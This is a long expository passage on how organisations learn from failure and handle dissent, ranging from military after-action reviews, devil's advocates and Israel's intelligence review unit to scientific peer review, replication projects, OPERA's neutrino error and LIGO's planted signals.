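The facilitator opens the review by restating the aims, and the commander explains the plan. The group then goes through events in order, and the opposing side describes what it saw and intended. The facilitator mainly asks questions and tries to get junior soldiers to answer. Suppose a company reached a river an hour late. The commander may blame the drivers. A driver may say that the route on his map differed from the one in the order, and a sergeant may add that he noticed this the night before and assumed it was deliberate. The company now has to correct both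 the maps and the sergeant's reluctance to ask. The group finishes by agreeing what to keep and what to change, and if possible it repeats the task soon afterwards.

According to the Army's guide, the review is not a critique and nobody gives grades. This rule is hard to keep when a soldier's superior is in the room, but it matters because a soldier who expects his answer to affect his promotion has an incentive to agree with his superior.

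Experiments suggest that such reviews work quite well. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants, from medical and other settings, and found an average effect of d = 0.67, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). The average person or team that held a review therefore did better than about 75% of those that did not. This is a rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile. It does not mean that a team completed a quarter more work, although people often quote the result as a 25% improvement. Keiser and Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a slightly larger effect of 0.79.

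Both figures may be too high. The samples in the earlier analysis averaged only 46 people, and a study that divides 46 people into two equal groups estimates d with a margin of error of about 0.6. Small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, which raises the published average. Many of the studies used simulators or training exercises and measured performance soon afterwards on a similar task. They show that a crew which discusses one exercise does better in the next, but provide little evidence about whether such discussions lead an army to change its doctrine.

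The method is also limited because a review compares performance with the plan and the standard, which makes it mostly single-loop learning. A submarine crew that reviewed each attack well in 1942 would have improved its aim, but might well have blamed itself for misses caused by faulty torpedoes.

### Lessons that nobody applies

The Navy had evidence in 1938 that its torpedoes ran too deep. A year later Newport reported that magnetic exploders were going off early for no known reason. A physicist spent a week there, found four causes, and told the Bureau that the engineers were not testing the device properly. The head of the Bureau ordered improvements, but they were inadequate, and the fleet went to war with the same exploder.

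NASA has had similar trouble. After Starliner's first uncrewed flight went wrong in 2019, NASA said it would assess Boeing's workplace culture before any astronauts flew, and would improve its own involvement in the company's work. Six years later, NASA's investigators found leadership failures at both NASA and Boeing. The agency also keeps a database of lessons from past projects, but its Inspector General reported in 2012 that project managers rarely consulted it.

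To use a lessons database, a busy manager has to guess that somebody has met the same problem, search for it under the right words, and then spend money on a danger that has not yet appeared. The person who wrote the lesson has usually moved to another job, and nobody is responsible for checking whether anything changed. Writers also tend to make lessons general so that they apply to many projects, but general advice such as "test realistically" is easy to agree with and ignore.

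In 1943 Admiral William Blandy, who then led the Bureau of Ordnance, wrote to Newport that its failure to question the Mark 14 torpedo's design "reflects discredit" on both the station and the Bureau. He also ordered, as permanent policy, that the Navy adopt no torpedo device until it had passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions. The order applied to every new device, so an engineer at Newport could follow it without remembering the Mark 14.

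## Appointed critics: devil's advocates, red teams and dissent channels

Admiral Blandy's order made realistic tests compulsory for every new torpedo device. Some organisations have tried to make criticism compulsory too, by appointing people to criticise. Rodney Rocha wrote an e-mail about *Columbia* but never sent it. If objecting had been his job, he would have needed less courage to do it, and NASA could have given him time to study the problem and a place at the meeting.

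The title "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 employed a lawyer to argue against each proposed saint. It now means a person assigned to argue against a proposal, regardless of their own view. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or think as the adversary would. A dissent channel gives any member of an organisation a protected way to send an objection to its leaders.

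| | Who criticises | What they can see | Who hears them | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate in a meeting | A member chosen by the chair | What the group sees | The group | Only in discussion |
| Israeli military intelligence's review unit | Intelligence officers | Secret intelligence | Senior officers and ministers | No known duty to reply |
| Red team in a war game | Officers chosen by the organisers | Usually what an enemy would know | The other players and the organisers | Yes during the game, but not afterwards |
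| US State Department's Dissent Channel | Any American employee | What their own job lets them see | The Secretary of State and a few senior officials | Yes, normally within 30 to 60 working days |

When a critic is required to object, a commander learns nothing from the mere fact that they objected. The candid adviser described earlier objected to 80% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones, so each objection multiplied the odds of a flaw by eight. An objection from a devil's advocate who objects to every plan leaves those odds unchanged. The commander can learn only from the evidence and reasoning in the objection, which take effort to follow.

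### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether people take that trouble. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two other people also favoured a low award. A third person, B, agreed with them in some groups; in others, B argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The experimenters had written everyone's arguments in advance, and B made the same arguments for a high award whether sincere or playing devil's advocate.

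Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held, while those who had heard sincere dissent considered other views. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, followed this up by counting and grading the solutions people proposed, and varied whether participants knew the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter produced better results than the advocate in every version. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

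These experiments measured thoughts and proposals, and a compensation case has no correct answer, so they do not show that sincere dissent leads to better decisions. They also compare the devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter, whom the organisation may not have. If nobody disagrees, the chair needs to know whether an advocate is better than no critic.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocacy found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people exposed to an advocate made better judgements than people who were not. The experiments usually compared devil's advocacy with an "expert" procedure, in which people receive a recommended plan and no organised criticism. Some also tested dialectical inquiry, in which a second team builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical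 inquiry effects* that earlier research had found both methods better than the expert procedure.

It is less clear that the criticism itself caused the improvement. A group that uses a devil's advocate also has to set out its assumptions, hear them challenged and revise the plan. The group might have improved almost as much by following those steps with a weak critic.

Another experiment, reported in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), suggests that a devil's advocate works best where real disagreement already exists. Participants said how they would divide money between two options, and were then put in groups of three that either agreed or disagreed. Some groups also had a devil's advocate. Groups that both disagreed beforehand and had an advocate were less inclined to keep backing a losing option. An advocate may therefore be most useful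 for making a group listen to a doubt that one of its members already has.

### Groups that hold the answer in pieces

A staff can also go wrong even when nobody has suppressed anything, because each officer knows a different part of the truth. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) studied it with 135 groups of three students, who had to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot.

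The full file listed ten facts about each candidate. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student in the main experiment saw only six of the ten facts about each candidate. They saw three good and three bad points for C, and four good and two bad for each rival, so most preferred a rival. A group could discover that C was best only by pooling what its members knew. The experimenters recorded each student's preference before the discussion and used it to form the groups.

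| Members' preferences before the discussion | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Had seen the full file | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when every member had favoured a wrong candidate before the discussion. The odds of choosing correctly were about 4.6 times higher in groups that disagreed than in groups that agreed, and another 4.6 times higher if one member had favoured the right candidate. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one group, the students found that they all favoured the same candidate and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts.

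It is less certain that disagreement helps when every member of the group is wrong. Only two of the 28 unanimous groups succeeded, and with one more success the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test. In the original hidden-profile experiment of 1985, groups that disagreed did no better than groups that agreed (12% of them found the answer, against 24%). Groups with one correct member may also have succeeded more often because students who picked C from half the facts were more able or more persuasive than the rest.

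Students only partly resemble a military staff. Those in the pilot experiment had an average age of 24, had no rank or career at stake, and worked together for less than an hour. The experimenters told them that one candidate was clearly the best and that each of them held unique information. A staff officer seldom knows either of those things, and may have to contradict the person who writes his annual report. Staff officers do, however, know their subject and can send for a missing file. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared these methods among middle managers and also found that organised conflict led to better decisions than seeking consensus. The effects probably run in the same direction in military staffs, but there is little reason to expect them to be the same size.

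Commanders can apply the findings of the pilot experiment without appointing a critic. They can ask each officer for a written judgement before the meeting, which reveals disagreement before the group settles on a preferred option.

### Israel's review unit

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, surprising it almost completely. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. It therefore took the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal for an exercise. Days before the attack, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in the south, wrote that the exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass his papers on. Israel had also gone on alert that spring, at considerable expense, and the false alarm had strengthened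 the position of officers who thought war unlikely.

A commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, recommended that Israel stop relying on a single body for its assessments. Military intelligence then set up a review unit to argue against its own conclusions, known as *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". The unit's officers write directly to senior commanders and ministers, so an analyst's superior cannot stop their papers the way Siman-Tov's superior stopped his.

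On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the attack of 1973, Hamas broke through the border from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostages. In a letter that December, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the head of the review unit said he had circulated two papers, on 21 and 26 September, "among all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon". He said he had made the same case at an annual intelligence conference on 26 September and at a meeting before the head of military intelligence the next day.

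By his account, he argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was improving its relations with Saudi Arabia and because Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering. This challenged the prevailing belief that Hamas wanted quiet. But he gave this account of his own foresight two months after the disaster, and "confrontation" could have meant another exchange of rockets. He recalled basing his argument on politics, not on any sign that Hamas was about to cross the border, so a minister could have accepted it and still left the border thinly defended.

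Other people had the details that his argument lacked. By 2018 the army had obtained an early version of Hamas's invasion plan, which it code-named "Jericho Wall", and in May 2022 it obtained a more detailed one. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the forces Hamas hoped to build rather than an attack it was preparing. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said he did not learn of the plan until late October, after the war had begun.

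A warrant officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, did take it seriously. Shortly before the attack the officer, whom the army calls "V.", wrote to the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division and others that this was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied to V.'s warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." The American research institute IDA quotes both messages. V. had evidence of how Hamas would attack, and the head of the review unit had an argument about why it would attack soon. As in the pilot experiment, the evidence and the argument were far more useful together, but the review unit's direct access to ministers did not bring them together.

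### What the inquiries found

In the first days after the October 7 attack, some analysts thought Israeli intelligence had received no warning. *The October 7 Attack* (Wyss, 2024) lists this among several early "facts" that later proved doubtful or false. In February 2025, the army published its own investigation, which admitted a "complete failure" and found that the army had grossly underestimated Hamas (Sasipornkarn, 2025, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*). The investigation did not blame any individual.

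A retired general, Sami Turgeman, then led a committee that spent five months reviewing 25 of the army's internal investigations. Ynetnews reported in November 2025 that the committee found long-standing failures of structure, culture and intelligence. Bob reports in *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* that the committee judged that the army needed to repeat five of them. The first round of investigations had also left out the handling of the invasion plan, and in December the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to examine it.

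In July 2026, before finishing his work, Numa described his team's preliminary view that the army had enough information but misread it, as Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reported in *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*. Reports of a plan to break through the Gaza Division's defences had arrived since 2016 or 2017. In 2018 the army ordered its planners to study the threat, but no significant operational work followed. The belief that Israel had deterred Hamas lasted through three chiefs of staff and several heads of intelligence. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes Numa as saying, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas."

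Much else is still disputed. Dozens of intelligence reservists accused the army of stifling dissent, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*. Their complaint fits the lieutenant colonel's reply to V., but they wanted to change the institution they were describing. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer has filed objections to the army's decision to blame him personally, Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026) reported on 6 October. In June the State Comptroller, the government's auditor, said that the High Court had frozen eight of his reports, four of them on the core of the failure, according to Arutz Sheva's *מבקר המדינה* (2026).

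On 4 October 2026, almost three years after the attack, the army declared its investigations concluded. JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) reported that Zamir gave V. a certificate for "intellectual courage" and told senior officers that the army must not permit "people-pleasing discourse". The next day Oren Solomon, a reserve brigadier general who had helped lead the earlier investigations, complained that Numa's findings on who ignored the warning were still unpublished after ten months. In Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה* (2026) he alleged that the army was withholding them for political reasons, because they would embarrass Zamir and a former chief of staff, but he offered no proof of this motive.

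### Was it groupthink?

In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) names groupthink as one of the patterns shared by the failures of 1973 and 2023. The psychologist Irving Janis, who popularised the term in 1972, argued that close-knit groups of decision-makers come to value agreement so highly that they stop testing their ideas. His best-known example was President Kennedy's approval of the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. One of his remedies was to appoint a devil's advocate.

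The evidence for groupthink is weaker than its fame suggests. Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended. Later researchers often asked people to rate retrospectively how much a group had disagreed. Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues object that someone who knows a decision failed may assume that nobody argued, so these ratings may only reflect what people believe about successful groups. In laboratory tests, close-knit groups have not consistently made worse decisions than others.

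Groupthink also fits the Israeli failure poorly. Janis described small groups whose members know one another and want to stay friends. The belief about Hamas survived repeated changes of commander, so it did not depend on friendships within any one group. Each new commander inherited the belief from his staff, and years of relative quiet seemed to confirm it. That resembles NASA's gradual acceptance of damaged O-rings more than the consensus among Kennedy's advisers. A devil's advocate can break up a false consensus in the commander's meeting, but may do little about an assumption that shapes how the whole organisation interprets evidence.

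### The Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Employees can use it to disagree with foreign policy when they cannot get a full hearing through ordinary channels, but not to complain about pay or management. Messages go to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's own policy advisers, who pass them to the Secretary and a few senior officials. The staff must acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals but do not require anyone to change the policy.

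The best-known Dissent Channel messages mostly failed to change policy. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, forwarded a protest from 20 officials about the US government's silence while Pakistan's army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon continued to support Pakistan, and his administration recalled Blood. In 2016, 51 diplomats urged air strikes against the Syrian government, which President Obama did not order. In January 2017, about 1,000 people signed a message against President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. His spokesman replied that they should "either get with the program or they can go".

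These cases may give too gloomy a picture, since the department keeps most messages secret and the press tends to hear of angry ones. A message with 1,000 signatures is also more like a petition than advice. The Secretary learns from it how many people object, but he probably knows their reasons already.

A message from Kabul in July 2021 was more useful because it came from people who were there and proposed specific steps. About two dozen embassy staff warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged the department to speed up its evacuation. The day after they wrote, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with American forces, but it must have begun planning these before it read the message. The Afghan government fell 33 days after the message, so a reply that took the full 60 working days allowed would have arrived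 too late.

The channel's protection became less certain in 2025. In February Trump ordered that diplomats who failed to carry out his policies faithfully could face discipline, including dismissal. The order concerns disobedience rather than dissent, but staff deciding whether to sign a dissent message might doubt that their superiors would respect the distinction. In March more than 700 staff of the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) signed a protest against the dismantling of USAID, intended for the Dissent Channel. By July the State Department had absorbed what remained of the agency.

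### Objections that have to be answered

Lindemann's challenge to the estimate of German bombing capacity in 1940 worked because it concerned a number, which Elmhirst's section could check against new evidence. The head of Israel's review unit challenged a belief about what Hamas wanted, which no single piece of evidence could settle, so his readers could find his argument interesting and move on. Requiring them to reply would have helped only if they also had to name the evidence that would prove him right and who was looking for it. Anyone looking for signs of an attack would have had good reason to ask for the invasion plan and to talk to V.

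Leaders can also act on an objection they do not believe. A precaution is worth taking if the chance of disaster is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose that keeping extra troops on the border for a month would cost a hundredth as much as a surprise attack, and would prevent one. A general who thought his critic was 95% likely to be wrong should still send them. But if the critic raises such an alarm every month, the costs add up and people stop responding, as the false alarm of 1973 showed. The critic therefore has to choose which warnings deserve action, and a devil's advocate who must oppose everything cannot do that.

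Simply having an appointed critic can give leaders false comfort. Israeli ministers knew that a special unit challenged the army's assessments, and some may have assumed that any belief that survived those challenges was sound. An outsider can check for this by asking which decisions the critic has changed in the past few years. If nobody can name one, either the organisation has made unusually good decisions or it keeps the critic only for show.

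A red team can make its objection harder to dismiss by winning. In the summer of 2002 the American armed forces held a war game called Millennium Challenge, which cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy force. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that the Americans could not intercept them, then attacked with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats, and sank 16 American warships in the simulation. The organisers restored the fleet and restricted what he could do. Van Riper gave up his command in protest, and the American side went on to win.

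The organisers had a fair reason to restart the game, because thousands of people had gathered to practise operations that required a fleet. But they could still have recorded the sinking as a result that had to be explained before anyone claimed the new methods worked. Van Riper complained that they instead presented the exercise as proof of those methods.

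## How scientific institutions correct findings and treat dissenters

The organisers of Millennium Challenge could restore a sunken fleet because they controlled the whole exercise, but nobody has that kind of control over science. A physicist in Chicago can test a claim made in Geneva without asking permission, and may become famous by disproving it. In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton named "organised scepticism" as one of the norms of science, meaning that scientists suspend judgement on a claim until they have examined its evidence and logic.

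Individual scientists often fall short of this norm. When Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied rocks from the Apollo Moon landings, they rated some of the scientists who defended their own theories most stubbornly as among the best researchers in the field. Stubbornness can be useful, since a good idea may need a defender until better evidence arrives. But it means other people have to check the defender's claims, and scientists have developed several ways to do this.

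### Peer review

Before publishing a paper, a journal usually asks two or three specialists to criticise it. They can spot a missing comparison group, an unsuitable statistical test or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. In an experiment published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent papers containing nine deliberate major errors to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 of the nine in the first paper, or 29%. If each of three reviewers had a 29% chance of spotting a given error, all three would miss it 36% of the time (0.71³). Subtle errors would escape more often, because an error that one reviewer misses is probably hard for the others to see too.

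Reviewers seldom see the raw data and almost never visit the laboratory, so they usually miss careful fraud and faulty equipment. They can also block a correct paper that contradicts their own work. Many journals hide reviewers' names from the author, which lets a junior scientist criticise a famous one safely but also protects a jealous rival from being identified.

### Replication

Replicating a study means testing the same question again with new evidence. This can expose a fluke that no reviewer could detect, because the paper reporting it may be honest and well argued. In 2015 the psychologist Brian Nosek and his colleagues published their attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies. Their results matched the originals 39% of the time, as Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times. That figure is based on the replicating teams' own judgement, and by the usual test of statistical significance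 it was 36%.

A much larger project, SCORE, reported its results in April 2026. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the programme, which involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). They started from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields such as economics, psychology and sociology. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that about 49% of the 164 papers they managed to retest replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.

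Other definitions of success gave rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from combining the original data with the new data, which counts the disputed evidence as support for itself. Effect sizes are more informative. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A researcher needs about 120 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but about 780 to detect one of 0.10. Anyone who relied on the published figure would recruit less than a sixth of the people needed.

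Honest researchers could produce a replication rate like this if journals published only positive results. In a hypothetical case, suppose they test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. If their studies detect half of the true ideas and wrongly support 5% of the false ones, they will get 50 correct positive results and 45 false ones. If journals publish only those 95, nearly half of the published findings will be false.

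A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was wrong, because circumstances may have changed or the new experiment may be faulty. The SCORE researchers give the example of a 2009 study of American politics that used President Obama as its subject. A team repeating it today would have to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president. In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026) tested laboratory experiments from Brazil with the help of 56 research groups (a figure from The Scientist). Between 20% and 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on the definition of success (Ovenden, 2026, *What a 7-Year Replication Project Says About Your Lab*). But the project later ruled out 53 of the 143 replications the groups started, more than a third. Unclear protocols and poor records were common problems,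 so the groups had some of the same weaknesses as the scientists whose work they were checking.

### Retraction

Journals retract papers, formally withdrawing them as unreliable, mainly because of misconduct that reviewers missed. In 2012 Ferric Fang and colleagues examined 2,047 retracted biomedical papers and attributed 67% of the retractions to misconduct and 21% to error. An honest scientist may therefore resist a retraction because it seems like an accusation of misconduct.

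In December 2010 the journal *Science* published a claim that a bacterium from a Californian lake could use arsenic in place of phosphorus in its DNA. Two other teams published contrary results in July 2012, and few biologists believed the claim after that, but *Science* did not retract the paper until July 2025, 13 years later. The journal said that the experiments did not support the conclusions, but it did not allege misconduct. The researchers objected to the retraction.

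Even a prompt retraction may not reach the people who rely on the paper. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider studied about 13,000 passages in which biomedical authors cited a paper after its retraction. Only about 5% mentioned the retraction.

### Registered reports

For a registered report, scientists submit their question and method before they collect the data, so reviewers can correct the design first. The journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the scientists follow the plan, so they no longer have a reason to search their data for a positive result.

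Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared the two kinds of psychology paper in 2021. They looked at whether the data supported the first hypothesis each paper tested:

| | Papers | Supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary papers | 152 | 96% |
| Registered reports | 71 | 44% |

Bias in ordinary papers explains only part of the difference. More than half of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may choose this format for ideas they already doubt. Yet only half of the registered reports that tested new ideas got a positive result, and it is hard to believe that psychologists who publish in the ordinary way predict their results correctly 96% of the time.

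A registered report can still contain a badly chosen measure if the reviewers share the authors' assumptions. The format also suits planned tests better than accidental discoveries. For example, Freeman Dyson's finding that experience did not protect bomber crews mattered because of a question nobody had planned to ask.

### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a test together and say in advance which results would count against each side. This can reveal differences in method that neither side knew about. In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. With a colleague, Edwin Locke, as mediator, they compared their procedures and ran new experiments. Most of the disagreement arose because Erez was curt when she gave people goals without consulting them,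 while Latham explained the reasons for the goals.

In April 2025 a large team published such a test of two theories of consciousness in *Nature*. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how far a system's parts form a unified whole. Its supporters predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the front of the brain is important in this. Its supporters predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it vanished. The team used three methods to record brain activity in 256 people. They did not find the lasting synchronisation, and generally did not find the second burst.

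After the team announced early findings in 2023, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the press had treated the theory as a leading one and that the experiment had not tested its central claims. Others thought the label was unfair because the theory's supporters had just put it to a test. Supporters of both theories also questioned how much the failed predictions mattered.

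Both sides had agreed on the predictions but not on how much a failure should count. A prediction can fail because the theory is wrong, or because of a wrong assumption about where activity will occur or whether the instruments can detect it. Suppose a result is 90% likely if a theory is true and 40% likely if it is false. If the result fails to appear, the odds on the theory should fall to a sixth of what they were (10% ÷ 60%). If the result is only 50% likely when the theory is true, the odds should fall only to five-sixths (50% ÷ 60%). Opponents could write down these percentages before the experiment, which would make it harder to call a prediction unimportant after it failed. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who popularised adversarial collaboration, said it rarely changed the participants' minds. It may have more influence on younger scientists who have not yet taken a side.

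### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA team of physicists reported that subatomic particles called neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The neutrinos had gone 730 kilometres through the ground from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector in Italy, and had apparently arrived 61 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The team put the uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds, a sixth of that difference.

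The team spent months looking for a mistake, then put the paper online, presented it at CERN and asked other physicists to examine it. Some members thought this was premature and did not sign the paper.

Outsiders had good reason to doubt OPERA's finding that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star 168,000 light years away reached Earth about three hours before its light, roughly as theory predicted. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. Those neutrinos had much less energy than the ones OPERA measured, so the comparison was not decisive.

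CERN had been sending neutrinos in long pulses, and a mistake in matching each neutrino to its place in the pulse could have made them seem to arrive early. That autumn CERN sent much shorter pulses, and 20 more neutrinos still arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. The repeat ruled out a matching error, but it used the same clock as before.

In February 2012 the team announced that it had found a badly connected optical fibre, which carried the time signal from a satellite receiver to the detector's main clock. The fault delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the clock ran late and the neutrinos appeared early. A smaller fault in the clock had the opposite effect. To check this, the physicists used particles from space that had passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector. The times recorded by the two detectors had drifted apart by about 73 nanoseconds in 2008 and stayed that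 way until the end of 2011. In March physicists on ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, reported that its neutrinos had travelled at the speed of light.

OPERA's estimate of its uncertainty covered only the errors the team had thought of. Collecting more neutrinos would have made the wrong answer look more precise, just as more raids would have done for the misleading MONICA radar figures. Publishing early brought criticism and a rival measurement, though members of the team found the loose cable themselves. Two of the team's leaders resigned that March after a vote of no confidence split their colleagues. If other physicists concluded that announcing a strange result is dangerous, they may wait longer to disclose the next one.

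### LIGO's false signal

LIGO, an American observatory, looks for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. On 16 September 2010 a few people there secretly moved the mirrors in its detectors to imitate the collision of two distant stars or black holes. The other scientists knew that somebody might do this, but not when. The analysts noticed the signal within minutes and worked on it for six months. They calculated that noise alone would produce such a signal less than once in 7,000 years, and they wrote a paper announcing the discovery. At a meeting in California in March 2011, a colleague told them that the signal was fake.

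The organisers knew the right answer, so they could check whether the analysts reached it, which is not possible in ordinary research. In an earlier test in 2007, the analysts noticed a planted signal but were not confident enough to claim it, so they would have missed a discovery if it had been real. Two tests are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but they showed where the analysts' procedures were slow or too strict. The possibility that a signal was fake also gave everyone a reason to look for faults before becoming attached to a result.

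A planted signal tests whether analysts can recognise a real one, but it is much less useful for finding a fault that imitates a discovery, as OPERA's cable did. The method also requires trust, since colleagues spent months working on a planted signal after agreeing in advance that they might be deceived. When LIGO picked up a strong signal on 14 September 2015, the analysts first asked whether it was another test. Their leaders told them it was not, and it became the first direct detection of gravitational waves. An air force could similarly test its photograph interpreters by slipping in pictures of places it had already identified.

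### When a leading scientist dies

Formal checks do not show how often scientists avoid challenging a powerful colleague. In 2019, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin looked for evidence by comparing the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar fields whose leading figures had lived.

After the scientists died, their former collaborators published less in the field. People who had never worked with the scientists published over 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these people were new to the field and drew on different earlier research.

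Few of the famous scientists held positions from which they could reject rivals' papers or grants, so direct blocking is unlikely to be the main reason outsiders stayed away. The study found more evidence that outsiders were deterred because a close group of collaborators dominated the field, or because they did not expect to be able to compete with its leader. Such deference resembles the silence of a subordinate who never tests whether his commander would listen. The study does not show that the dead scientists had been wrong, and some newcomers may have found room for a different and equally good line of work.

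### Lysenko

The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected the theory of genes and claimed that plants could pass on changes caused by their surroundings. He promised to increase harvests quickly, and Stalin supported him. In 1940 the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, who had criticised Lysenko. Vavilov died in prison in 1943.

At a meeting of the agricultural academy in August 1948, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Several opponents publicly recanted. By common estimates, about 3,000 biologists lost their posts, and universities stopped teaching genetics. Nikita Khrushchev also protected Lysenko, who kept much of his power until 1965, after Khrushchev's fall.

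Lysenko's claims about harvests were easy to test, but he relied heavily on questionnaires filled in by collective farms. Like bomber crews describing their own raids, farm managers had reason to overstate their success, but they faced a much greater penalty for reporting failure. Geneticists abroad could do little, because the state could dismiss their criticism as hostile propaganda.

Lysenko had himself begun as a critic of established scientists, so his case does not show that institutions should always side with challengers. The harm came from the state ending the argument by force. Soviet physics largely escaped this treatment. Officials planned a similar meeting in 1949 to attack modern physics but cancelled it, probably because Stalin needed the physicists to build an atomic bomb, and a failed test would have been impossible to hide.

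### The declarations of 2025

American government scientists who protested in 2025 had protections that Soviet biologists lacked, including a free press and independent courts. In June, staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, sent their director, Jay Bhattacharya, a letter called the Bethesda Declaration. Ninety-two employees signed it by name and another 250 supported it anonymously, according to TRT World's *'We dissent'*. They modelled it on the Great Barrington Declaration, which Bhattacharya had helped write in 2020 to protest against Covid lockdowns. Before taking office, he had called dissent "the very essence of science".

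The signers alleged that political priorities had overridden patients' safety and the careful use of public money. They said the NIH had ended 2,100 research grants worth more than $12 billion, and that this had cut off tuberculosis patients in Haiti from their antibiotics in the middle of treatment. They also argued that ending a $5 million study when it was 80% complete "does not save $1 million" but wastes $4 million. Ending it does save $1 million, because the other $4 million has already been spent. Their stronger point was that the last $1 million would have bought usable results from the whole study.

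Bhattacharya said that the letter contained misconceptions but that respectful dissent was productive, and he met some of the signers in July. Most signers faced no penalty. PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026) reports that the NIH put one on paid leave for about six months and then reinstated them.

In June 2026 dozens of current and former staff published a report saying that conditions had worsened. One of them told R&D World (*NIH employees warn of ‘institutionalized destruction’*, 2026) that an algorithm searched grants for unwelcome words, and that staff then had to ask researchers to change the wording. A health department spokeswoman replied that Bhattacharya was still open to talking directly with the authors. According to the signers, he had tolerated their dissent but had not acted on most of it.

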